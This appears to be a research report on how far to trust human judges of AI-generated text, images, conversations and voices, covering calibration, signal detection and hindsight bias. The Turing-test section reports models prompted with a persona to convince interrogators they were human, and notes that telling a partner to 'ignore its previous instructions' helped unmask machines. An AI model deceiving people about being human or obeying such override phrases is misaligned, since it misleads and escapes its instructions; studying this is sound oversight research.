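# How far to trust human judges of machine output: confidence, hindsight and after-the-fact reasons

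## What a judge produces and how it can be scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write essays, hold conversations and make realistic images of events that never happened. People often have to decide whether a machine or a person produced such material. Teachers face this question with homework, insurers with pictures of dented cars, and social media users with other accounts. Some plans for keeping AI systems safe also depend on a person reading a system's output and deciding whether it is acceptable. In this report, a judge is anyone who makes either kind of decision, and a verdict is the decision itself. How far to trust a judge depends on how often their verdicts are right, whether they can tell a sound verdict from a guess, and whether their explanation of how they reached a verdict is true. Most of the tools for measuring these things predate today's AI systems and come from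 experiments on perception and from general-knowledge quizzes.

### The parts of a single trial

A judge reads a passage of about a hundred words in which a man called Patrik says that he is a mycologist, that his life is full of mushrooms, and that he loves their smell, their shape and the way they come up after rain. The judge answers "machine" and puts the chance of being right at 80%. Asked why, the judge says the passage is repetitive, with too many sentences beginning "I love". The experimenter then reveals that a machine did write it.

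The judge is invented, but the passage comes from a real experiment with 254 native Czech speakers, which Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) described in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the passage in Czech. Participants saw a human text and a machine text side by side, picked the one they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group saw the right answer after every pair, while the other saw the answers only at the end.

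The invented trial produces a verdict, a confidence, a stated reason and a memory of the trial, and each needs its own test. The verdict is right or wrong. One trial cannot show whether 80% was the right confidence, because a judge who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. The stated reason can fail in two ways. Repetition may be a poor sign of machine writing, or it may be a good sign that played no part in this judge's verdict. In the second case the explanation is a confabulation, a sincere but mistaken account of one's own judgment. The judge's memory of the trial is open to hindsight bias. Once the answer is out, Patrik and his mushrooms may seem to have been obviously mechanical from the first line. The judge therefore has to record the confidence before seeing the answer, as Milička and colleagues' participants did by pressing a button to commit themselves before any feedback.

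### Telling items apart, and leaning one way

Verdicts are the easiest of the four to score, but they are also easy to score badly. Suppose a judge reads 100 texts, 50 from a machine and 50 from people. The hit rate is the share of the machine texts that the judge correctly calls "machine", and the false alarm rate is the share of the human texts that the judge wrongly calls "machine".

If the judge calls all 100 texts "machine", which can be done without reading them, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%. The hit rate alone would make this judge look perfect. Percent correct depends on the mix of texts. It is 50% here because half the texts are machine-written, but with 90 machine texts and 10 human ones it would be 90%, even though the judge would be no better at telling them apart.

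Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, deals with this by separating sensitivity from response bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives a short account of it. Applied to texts, the theory treats each one as giving the judge some amount of evidence for "machine". Machine texts give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "machine" whenever the evidence is above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Response bias depends on where the cut-off is, and a judge can move it at will without changing sensitivity, for instance when missing a cheat would be worse than making a false accusation.

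Sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A common measure of response bias is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is zero for a judge with no bias, negative for one who leans towards "machine" and positive for one who leans towards "human". Three invented judges, each with 50 machine texts and 50 human ones, show how the measures differ.

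| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Correct out of 100 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything "machine" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −2.3 |
| Even-handed | 42 | 8 | 84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 49 | 25 | 74 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

The suspicious judge and the even-handed judge tell the texts apart about equally well. The ten-point gap in percent correct comes entirely from the suspicious judge's leaning. The top row needs a small correction because z(1) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality* uses the usual one, which is to add 0.5 to the count in the empty cell.

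Real judges who give both answers can also come close to the top row's zero. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put people into small text-chat groups to work on a shared task. Some teammates were AI agents that the researchers had built on large language models, which participants were told only afterwards. The 786 participants made 1,572 judgments. They identified 31.7% of the AI teammates but also called 27.6% of the human teammates AI. Their d′ was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, so the data are compatible with no sensitivity at all.

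Yan and colleagues describe their participants' leaning towards "human" as slight. They base this on a measure called β, which stays close to 1 whenever sensitivity is close to zero, however strongly people lean. The criterion c, worked out from the same two rates, is about 0.54, and that is a substantial leaning. Participants answered "AI" only 462 times although 685 of the teammates were AI. (A "not sure" answer, of which there were 257, counts in these rates as a failure to say "AI".)

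The pattern was different for photographs. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people pictures of the kind that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes. Half were genuine and half came from six image generators: GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, Flux-2-Max, Hunyuan-Image-3.0 and Qwen-Image-Plus. People correctly identified 65.4% of the synthetic pictures but also judged 35.8% of the real ones to be synthetic, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 and a c of almost zero. They had some ability to tell the two apart and almost no bias towards either answer, so a different cut-off would not have helped them.

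Tan and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and its result shows how misleading percent correct can be. GPT-5.1 never called a real photograph synthetic, and it caught 32% of the synthetic ones. Because 1,200 of the 1,400 pictures in its test were synthetic, it got 41.9% correct overall, which looks worse than guessing by coin flip. When real and synthetic pictures count equally, its score is 66.1%.

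Researchers can also test whether leaning and ability are separate. *Represented but misread* (2026) used language models as judges, and the prompt sometimes stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If the theory describes the models' judgments, this statement should change the criterion but not d′.

### Scoring confidence

A judge is well calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. A calibration curve plots confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side, and a perfectly calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* gives the recommended number of verdicts as 200 for each level of confidence. No single participant in these experiments supplies that many, so published curves nearly always describe a group rather than an individual.

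The crudest summary is overconfidence, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct verdicts. A judge who states 80% confidence on each of 100 trials and is right on 55 is overconfident by 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, calculated for each trial and then averaged. A right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each of the 55 right verdicts adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each of the 45 wrong ones adds (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. The total is 2.2 + 28.8 = 31, or 0.31 per trial. Lower is better. A person who said 50% every time would score 0.25 however many verdicts were right, so this judge scores worse than that person despite being right slightly more often than chance.

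Saying 55% throughout would have repaired most of the damage to the judge's score, but the result would have been 0.2475, barely under the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To do better, the judge needs resolution, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose another judge is also right on 55 trials out of 100, but says 50% on 80 of them (and is right on 40) and 75% on the other 20 (and is right on 15). This judge is perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score falls to 0.2375. The gain looks small, but it is the useful part for a teacher or an editor, because it separates 20 texts that deserve a second look from 80 on which the judge did no better than chance.

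Another summary is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The judge who always says 80% has only one bin, so the error is 0.25, the same as the overconfidence. The two measures differ when overconfidence in some bins offsets underconfidence in others. Suppose a judge says 60% on half the trials and is right on 80% of those, then says 90% on the other half and is right on 70% of those. The judge's overconfidence is zero, but the expected calibration error is 0.20, and the judge is less accurate when more confident.

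Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, reported several of these measures for one group of judges. They showed each of 104 people 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Half were photographs, and the rest came from the generators FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-schnell, Playground v2, Playground v2.5 and Kolors. People were right 63.7% of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.142. The Brier score was 0.259, a little worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence. Always stating 64% would have given about 0.23. Resolution was also weak. The chance that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean confidence carried no information.

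### Ratings that are not probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability, which most experiments don't collect. If a judge marks 4 on a confidence scale from 1 to 5, one could read the mark as four fifths, which is 80%, or as three of the four steps up from the bottom, which is 75%. If the bottom of the scale means a pure guess, with a 50% chance of being right, the same mark becomes 87.5%. A judge who is right on 80% of the trials marked 4 is therefore calibrated under the first conversion, underconfident under the second and overconfident under the third.

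Tan and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 1, for guessing, to 7, for complete certainty, and chose to spread the seven points evenly between 50% and 100%. The average rating of 5.18 then stands for about 85%, and since participants were right on 64.8% of the pictures, they come out roughly 20 points overconfident. If the researchers had spread the points between 0% and 100%, the average would have stood for about 70% and the overconfidence would have been about 5 points. Starting at 50% is more sensible because the bottom of the scale was labelled "guessing", but nobody asked the participants whether a 5 meant 83%. Under either formula, accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7, which is evidence of resolution. Tan and colleagues call this confidence well calibrated, but the ratings alone cannot support that claim.

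A confidence scale from 0 to 100 can also be misinterpreted. In the study by Högemann and colleagues, 0 meant "not confident at all", but the analysis treated the number as a probability of being right. Participants chose between two answers, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The analysis therefore treated someone who guessed and marked 10 as claiming a 10% chance of being right, when they most likely meant that they had no idea. Participants who marked anything up to 60 were right 53% to 60% of the time, about what one would expect from people who were half guessing. This reading of the scale may explain some of the poor Brier score.

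Experimenters can avoid the problem by how they ask. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* describes the two standard ways. In the first, the judge picks an answer and then gives a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. In the second, the judge only gives a probability between 0% and 100% that one statement, such as "a machine wrote this", is true.

### Why hard tasks produce overconfidence

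If the machine texts are so good that nobody can do better than chance, a judge who says 60% is 10 points overconfident, and one who says 70% is 20 points overconfident. A judge can avoid being scored as overconfident only by saying 50% every time. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) pointed out in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that when the scale starts at 50% and accuracy is at or below 50%, the overconfidence score can only be zero or positive. When every answer is right, it can only be zero or negative.

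This is the extreme case of the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. In general-knowledge quizzes with two possible answers, people switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct. The pattern is clear in people's judgments of the images that Högemann and colleagues used. For pictures from FLUX.1-dev, people were right 29% of the time at an average confidence of 65, an overconfidence of 36 points. For pictures from Kolors, they were right 87% of the time at an average confidence of 71, an underconfidence of 16 points. Accuracy differed by 58 points between the two generators, while average confidence differed by only 6.

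Psychologists have long disagreed about what the effect means. Some attribute it to a fault in thinking, such as searching memory for support for an answer already picked. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that much depends on the questions. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so their questions contain more exceptions than everyday life does, and a person whose confidence suits everyday life will look overconfident on the quiz.

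Juslin and colleagues added that a good part of the effect is a statistical artifact. Confidence reports contain some random error, which can only raise the report of someone who feels they are guessing (50%) and only lower the report of someone who feels certain (100%). Accuracy is also used twice in the comparison, since it measures difficulty and is subtracted from confidence to give the overconfidence score. Suppose people's true accuracy and their confidence are both 75% on four quizzes. If luck makes the observed accuracy 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the "easy" quizzes show 5 points of underconfidence and the "hard" ones 5 points of overconfidence, even though all four are equally difficult.

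To see how much this matters, Juslin and colleagues gathered 130 sets of results from earlier quizzes. In 95 of them, the experimenters had picked the questions selectively or hadn't specified how they picked them. In the other 35, they had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the large cities of a country. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1 point when the questions were random. Juslin and colleagues then corrected the random-question results from their own laboratory for the two arithmetical problems. The slope relating overconfidence to accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20, with a margin of error that included zero.

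Merkle asked what kind of judge would not show the effect. If f is average confidence on a test and d is the share correct, then across many tests the covariance of d with overconfidence (f − d) equals the covariance of d with f, minus the variance of d. This is negative whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is nearly always. People who answer at random show the effect, and so do people whose confidence is perfect for every question, so its presence doesn't show how good a judge is.

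Other researchers still disagreed. Juslin and colleagues themselves quote the psychologist Keren, who held in 1997 that overconfidence had appeared even with randomly drawn questions and could not be dismissed as entirely a statistical artefact. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, complained that those who call overconfidence an artefact seem to be using the word "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain.

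A hard-easy effect among judges of machine output should also be interpreted with care. According to *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, the effect can appear simply because the experimenter knows how difficult each trial is and the person doing the task does not. Högemann and colleagues knew which generator had made each picture, but their participants didn't. A participant who sensibly gave 64% confidence for every picture would have been calibrated overall, yet after sorting by generator would have looked 35 points overconfident on FLUX.1-dev and 23 points underconfident on Kolors.

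If a teacher is 80% sure and right 55% of the time, the gap harms students whatever its cause. But the dispute does rule out a common inference, that people have become more overconfident because newer models have fooled them more often. Overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, so it rises when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, even if nobody's thinking has changed. Juslin and colleagues proposed that overconfidence would be clear evidence of a bias in thinking if it appeared on tasks where people are right more than 75% of the time. Human accuracy in the two image experiments was about 64% and 65%, so their overall overconfidence scores could not have met that test.

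### Confidence in a verdict and belief in a skill

"I am 80% sure about this one" and "I am good at spotting AI" are different claims, and a person can be wrong about one and right about the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted and found a systematic difference between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many answers they had got right. Merkle reads the evidence as showing that people guess their total score fairly well, and that their confidence in individual answers implies a less accurate total. A judge might say 80% on each of 100 texts and afterwards estimate 60 correct. If the true number is 55, the judge was overconfident by 25 points on the individual answers and by 5 on the total.

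In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish between overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. A judge who says in a survey that most people are probably better at the task may therefore still be too confident in each verdict.

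Högemann and colleagues collected both kinds of report. Before seeing the images, participants rated their general ability to recognise AI pictures from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.03. Those who rated themselves lowest got about 27 of the 50 images right and those who rated themselves highest got 34, but the trend was not statistically significant. When confidence in individual verdicts was scored, the people who had rated themselves 7 did worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 (lower is better), against 0.217 and 0.197 for those who had chosen 2 and 3. Few participants picked the ends of the scale, so the top group's score comes from a handful of people.

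## How well confidence matches accuracy when people try to spot machine output

A teacher who suspects that students have handed in machine-written work will probably act only on strong suspicions. This makes sense if people are right more often when they feel surer. Since 2023, researchers have tested this for texts, conversations, photographs, faces and voices, and the results depend heavily on what people were judging. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for some kinds of machine output and with more mistakes for others.

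### Czech texts, with and without feedback

In the experiment with the mushroom passage, Milička and colleagues took texts from Koditex, a collection of written and spoken Czech that covers many genres, and cut each text in two. They gave the first 500 words to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and told it to continue in the same manner and style. They then trimmed the machine's continuation and the real one to about 100 words each, which produced 672 pairs. In early 2025, each participant saw 17 randomly chosen pairs and three more that checked whether they were paying attention. Most participants had a university degree, and their average age was 24.

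For each pair of texts, participants picked the human one, rated their confidence and said which text was easier to read. Those who got no feedback until the end picked the human text in 55.4% of pairs (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 58.7%), while those who saw the right answer after every pair picked it in 65.1% (62.4% to 67.8%). The two groups were about equally confident, averaging 4.3 out of 7 without feedback and 4.2 with it, although their accuracy differed by almost ten percentage points.

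People without feedback were wrong more often when they were more confident, and this is the main finding, though the averages hide it. At low levels of confidence, participants with and without feedback did about equally well. Their accuracy diverged from about level 5 upwards, and at level 7 those without feedback judged fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance.

Milička and colleagues estimated the trend with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a right verdict from several factors at once. Without feedback, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds by 0.87 (p = 0.005), so the odds fell by more than half from level 1 to level 7. Starting from the group's average accuracy, this gives roughly 66% right at level 1 and 46% at level 7. These percentages are only a guide, because the regression also adjusts for factors such as readability and style.

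With feedback, each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.09, so accuracy rose from roughly 58% at level 1 to 70% at level 7. The slope was in the hoped-for direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Milička and colleagues say that people with feedback were confident primarily when they were right, but the regression doesn't support a claim that strong. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger. Their slopes differ by 0.23 on the regression's scale, with a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, feedback is the likely cause. It removed a harmful relation between confidence and accuracy and may have replaced it with a useful one.

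Readability may help explain why people were confident and wrong. In both groups, participants found the machine text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Anyone who always followed this rule would have been right only about 30% of the time. Without feedback, the odds of a correct verdict were nearly eight times as high when the participant found the human text easier. With feedback they were 3.4 times as high, so people had partly unlearned the rule. Participants who found one text much easier to read may have thought they had strong evidence, but it would usually have favoured the wrong answer. This is conjecture, since participants did not say how much easier the text was.

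People without feedback also seem to have expected machine writing to be stiff. They did better when GPT-4o's text was more static and formal than the human text, like an administrative document, and worse when it was livelier. Several people in this group were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a bad rule. Milička and colleagues found no such people in the group with feedback, where accuracy rose over the session. Average confidence showed no clear trend in either group, so feedback did not simply make people less confident. Frequent users of AI did no better than other people.

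In a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, which Milička and colleagues summarise, novice and experienced teachers tried to tell essays by learners of English from essays by an OpenAI model. Both groups were too confident. The novices generally could not tell the essays apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they did not expect a machine to write badly on purpose.

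### Conversations with a hidden partner

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell human from machine. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version of this game online. The interrogator talked with one partner for up to five minutes, then gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In the 4,730 games analysed, interrogators judged real humans to be human 66% of the time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it had the most effective of the researchers' prompts, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%. When the partner was a machine, more confident verdicts were more often correct. Confidence had no relation to accuracy when the partner was human. Some of the human partners pretended to be machines for fun, which would have made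 them harder to identify.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited people through Prolific, a paid-study website, and 402 interrogators played one game each. The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real humans 67%. Accuracy rose with confidence for ELIZA and, less clearly, for the two GPT models. When the partner was human, more confident interrogators were more likely to be wrong. One was 100% confident that a human was an AI because the replies were slow and the partner would not name a specific place they grew up.

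Interrogators who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average, which Jones and Bergen treat as a sign that they were not guessing at random. This suggests that they felt they had evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence was good. The Czech participants without feedback were most confident on pairs where they did worse than chance.

Separate results for human and machine partners can also mislead. When every partner in a group is a machine, "machine" is always the right answer, so comparing confident with unconfident verdicts amounts to comparing people who said "machine" with people who said "human". Suppose an interrogator meets 100 machines and 100 humans and cannot tell them apart. The interrogator says "machine" to half of each group, always with 80% confidence, and "human" to the rest, always with 60% confidence. Among the machine partners, every 80% verdict is right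 and every 60% verdict is wrong, so confidence seems to track accuracy very well. Among the human partners, every 80% verdict is wrong and every 60% verdict is right. Over all 200 partners, half the verdicts at each level are right, so confidence does not predict accuracy. People might well be surer when they say "machine", since an odd reply is more likely than a normal one to feel like proof. The results of 2023 and 2024 roughly fit this pattern, so the good calibration with machine partners is weaker evidence than it seems.

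The third test avoids the problem, because each interrogator talked with a human and a machine at the same time and had to pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant was interrogator in up to four rounds, and nobody learned the right answers until the end. The machine partners were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two different prompts. One told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The other also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table summarises 1,023 games.

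| Machine partner | Interrogator picked the real human | Relation of confidence to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 79% | positive |
| ELIZA | 77% | positive |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 64% | weaker |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 62% | weaker |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 44% | weaker |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 27% | reversed |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, and they were more likely to make this mistake when they were more confident. The persona was only a page of instructions, but without it, higher confidence didn't go with more mistakes against the same model. A judge who has learned how far to trust their confidence with one version of a system therefore can't assume that the lesson holds for another.

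After the last round, participants also estimated how accurate they had been. Undergraduates who gave higher estimates had been somewhat more accurate, but Prolific participants' estimates were not reliably related to their accuracy.

### What the interrogators gave as their reasons

Interrogators in all three tests could explain their verdicts, most often by pointing to linguistic style, such as spelling, tone or slang. Style accounted for 35% of the reasons in 2023, 43% in 2024 and 27% in 2025. Social and emotional traits accounted for 27% in 2023 and 24% in 2024, and the flow of the conversation was the second-largest group in 2025, at 23%. Knowledge and reasoning, which people once thought would give machines away, accounted for only 10% in 2024. These percentages are approximate, because the two people who sorted the reasons in 2024 agreed on only about half of the labels, and Jones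 and Bergen had GPT-4o do the sorting in 2025.

Many interrogators in 2025 gave no reason beyond a gut feeling, such as that they could "just tell", but they could still be highly confident. One was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 with the persona was the human because it had "human vibes", while the real human had "human imitation vibes". Another was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human, hoping that no real human would be as hostile as the other partner, who was the real human.

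Interrogators were right most often when the reason they gave for their verdict was how directly the partner dealt with questions, or that the partner did not know something an AI would know. Small talk was the most common approach, used in 61% of games, and asking about the weather was among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the partner to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried this. These are only correlations, since interrogators chose their own approach and some may have been better judges to begin with.

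### Photographs

People's confidence was more useful in the experiment with pictures from consumer and insurance disputes, where accuracy rose with confidence. By the conversion Tan and colleagues used, participants were too confident by about 28 points at a rating of 2 and 18 points at a rating of 7. An insurer who knew this could subtract about 20 points from each judge's confidence and still use it to decide which pictures to examine first. However, accuracy at a rating of 2 was only about 30%, which is odd because people who are close to guessing should be right about half the time.

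Participants also seemed to know when they were struggling. They answered "unsure" on 5.4% of the pictures. The fastest fifth of their verdicts took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. The Czech participants had also been quicker when they were more confident, but their speed did not predict accuracy. Confidence ratings from four AI models that judged the same pictures were a much less useful guide to accuracy than people's ratings. GPT-5.1, for example, was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 and 29% of the time when it rated it at 7.

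The rise in accuracy was measured on real photographs pooled with pictures from six generators, some much harder to detect than others. People caught 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51% of those from Flux-2-Max. Part of the rise may come from people being confident and correct about crude fakes. That is real and useful resolution, but it would shrink if forgers stopped using the weaker generators.

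Högemann and colleagues analysed each generator separately in their 2025 study of pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The table shows the share of each generator's pictures that people identified as AI-generated, and how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance level. The last two columns show average confidence under two readings of the 0-to-100 scale.

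| Generator | Correct | Chance that the right verdict was the surer one | Confidence read as a probability | Confidence if 0 means a pure guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 86.7% | 0.67 | 71% | 86% |
| Playground v2 | 82.7% | 0.69 | 71% | 86% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74.2% | 0.63 | 69% | 85% |
| Playground v2.5 | 68.3% | 0.65 | 67% | 83% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29.0% | 0.42 | 65% | 83% |

For four of the five generators, people were surer when they were right. For FLUX.1-dev they were surer when they were wrong, and in the highest band of confidence they were right only about 20% of the time. Each row contains only AI-generated pictures, so the problem with separate results for human and machine partners could arise here too. But it can't explain the FLUX.1-dev result, because if people had merely been surer whenever they answered "AI", they would have been surer when right for all five generators.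 Something about the FLUX.1-dev pictures made people confident that they were real.

It is less certain that this result applies to FLUX.1-dev in general, because it depends on five pictures that the researchers selected themselves. Högemann and colleagues found that differences between pictures accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether a verdict was right, while differences between judges accounted for less than 1%. The 5,200 verdicts therefore carried about as much information as 197 independent ones. Five other FLUX.1-dev pictures might have given quite a different result.

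Experience with AI may make people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. In the same study, people who regularly used AI tools had a Brier score of 0.272, against 0.207 for those who never did (lower is better), although the regular users identified slightly more pictures correctly. Högemann and colleagues suggest that experienced people are overconfident. Only 14 participants had never used AI tools, so this evidence is weak and the idea needs testing in a larger study.

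### Faces and voices

Comparing a study of photographs with a study of texts changes the people, the task and the machine all at once. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) kept the people the same, testing 172 adults aged 18 to 30 on 40 faces and 40 voices. Half the faces were photographs of real people and half came from Adobe Firefly, an image generator. Half the voices were recordings and half were clones made with a tool from ElevenLabs. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds, the average length of the voice clips, and could play each clip once. Before each task they studied labelled examples and did three practice trials with feedback, but they got no feedback during the task itself.

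Participants did better than chance with both faces and voices, but Ivory and colleagues found no evidence that people who were good with faces were also good with voices. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and they were more accurate when they were more confident about faces, but not about voices. An employee's confidence may therefore be a useful guide when judging a profile photograph, but not when judging the voice of a caller who claims to be a colleague.

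Older results make it unlikely that people can generally tell when their judgments about faces are right. Ivory and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miller and colleagues in which people were highly confident about synthetic faces and often wrong. The better result in 2026 may be due more to the Firefly pictures, or to the labelled examples participants studied first, than to faces themselves.

### What goes with good and bad calibration

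The difficulty of the task explains much of the pattern, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that an interrogator talks with a human and a machine and forms an impression of how much more human one of them seems. Over many games, the human's lead over the machine follows a bell curve with average m and a spread of 1. The interrogator picks whichever partner seems more human, and is more confident the larger the difference, k, between them. The chance of being right is then

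1 / (1 + e^(−2mk)).

With m = 0.8, the interrogator is right in 79% of games, the figure for GPT-4o. The interrogator is right 69% of the time when the difference seems slight (k = 0.5) and 96% of the time when it seems large (k = 2), so confidence is a good guide to accuracy. With m = 0, the machine is as convincing as a person, and confidence is uninformative because the interrogator is right half the time however large the difference seems. With m = −0.6, the machine is more convincing than a person, and the interrogator is right in 27% of games, the figure for GPT-4.5 with the persona. The interrogator is now right 35% of the time when the difference seems slight and only 8% of the time when it seems large, so high confidence is a sign of error, even though the interrogator reasons in the same way as before.

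This fits the 2025 conversations and the five image generators, where higher confidence went with lower accuracy only when people were right less than 30% of the time. It fits the Czech texts less well, because people without feedback were right slightly more than half the time and still did worse when they were surer. A mixture of pairs could produce that result. If 80 pairs out of 100 give faint impressions that lead to the right answer 60% of the time, and 20 give strong impressions that lead to it 40% of the time, the judge is right on 56 pairs overall but does worse on the pairs that felt clearest. The mistaken belief that humans write the more readable text could have given people strong but misleading impressions of a minority of pairs.

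Feedback has the best evidence, since Milička and colleagues assigned it at random, but that evidence comes from one experiment with one model. Participants learned what GPT-4o's Czech looked like in 2024, and nobody tested them on another model's writing afterwards. Most judges outside the laboratory also more closely resemble the group that got no feedback. A teacher who lets an essay pass seldom finds out whether a machine wrote it, and an accused student's denial doesn't show whether the accusation was right.

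The medium seems to matter less than these results first suggest. With photographs, higher confidence went with higher accuracy in some cases but with lower accuracy for FLUX.1-dev images. Conversations also showed both patterns. Ivory and colleagues used faces and voices from different generators, so even their comparison can't separate the effect of the medium from the quality of the fakes.

Whether people count as overconfident or underconfident depends on how their ratings are converted into chances of being right. Högemann and colleagues report that people were underconfident for every generator except FLUX.1-dev, which holds if a mark of 70 means a 70% chance of being right. If 0 meant a pure guess, as the last column of the table assumes, people were overconfident by 15 points for Playground v2.5 and 10 for FLUX.1-schnell, and their confidence was close to their accuracy for Playground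 v2 and Kolors. The 2025 Turing test labelled zero on its scale "total guess", so the interrogator who was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was human was claiming closer to a 93% chance of being right. For the Czech texts, the conversion that Tan and colleagues used would make people about 22 points overconfident without feedback and 12 with it, but the bottom of the Czech study's scale was labelled "very uncertain", which need not mean a guess. The choice of conversion doesn't affect whether confidence rises or falls with accuracy, because each one keeps the ratings in the same order.

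## How knowing the answer changes what people think they saw

Participants in these experiments rated their confidence before they learned who or what had made each item. Outside the laboratory, people seldom record such a rating. A teacher who learns in June that a chatbot wrote an essay from March has to recall how suspicious the essay seemed while already knowing the answer.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once one knows the answer, to judge it more predictable or obvious than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, reviewed a field of more than 800 papers and divided the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgment, as when a judge who had been unsure recalls having said "machine". Inevitability is the belief that the outcome could not have been different, for instance that only a machine could have written such a passage. Foreseeability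 is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome.

Hindsight bias can distort people's memory of their predictions without making the outcome seem more foreseeable or inevitable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their earlier expectations as, on average, 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. But after learning the outcome, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before. A judge who says "I would never have guessed that a machine wrote this" may therefore misremember the verdict they gave.

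### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a real event they were unlikely to know about. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group of students read only the account. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence stating the outcome. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four outcomes were false. All the students then estimated, based on the account, how likely each outcome had been.

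Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Estimates also rose from 21% to 38% for a Gurkha victory, from 32% to 48% for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and from 12% to 27% for a stalemate with one. The four groups' estimates for the outcomes they had read add up to 171%, although only one could have happened. Each group had only 20 students, but Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across several events, and the estimate rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

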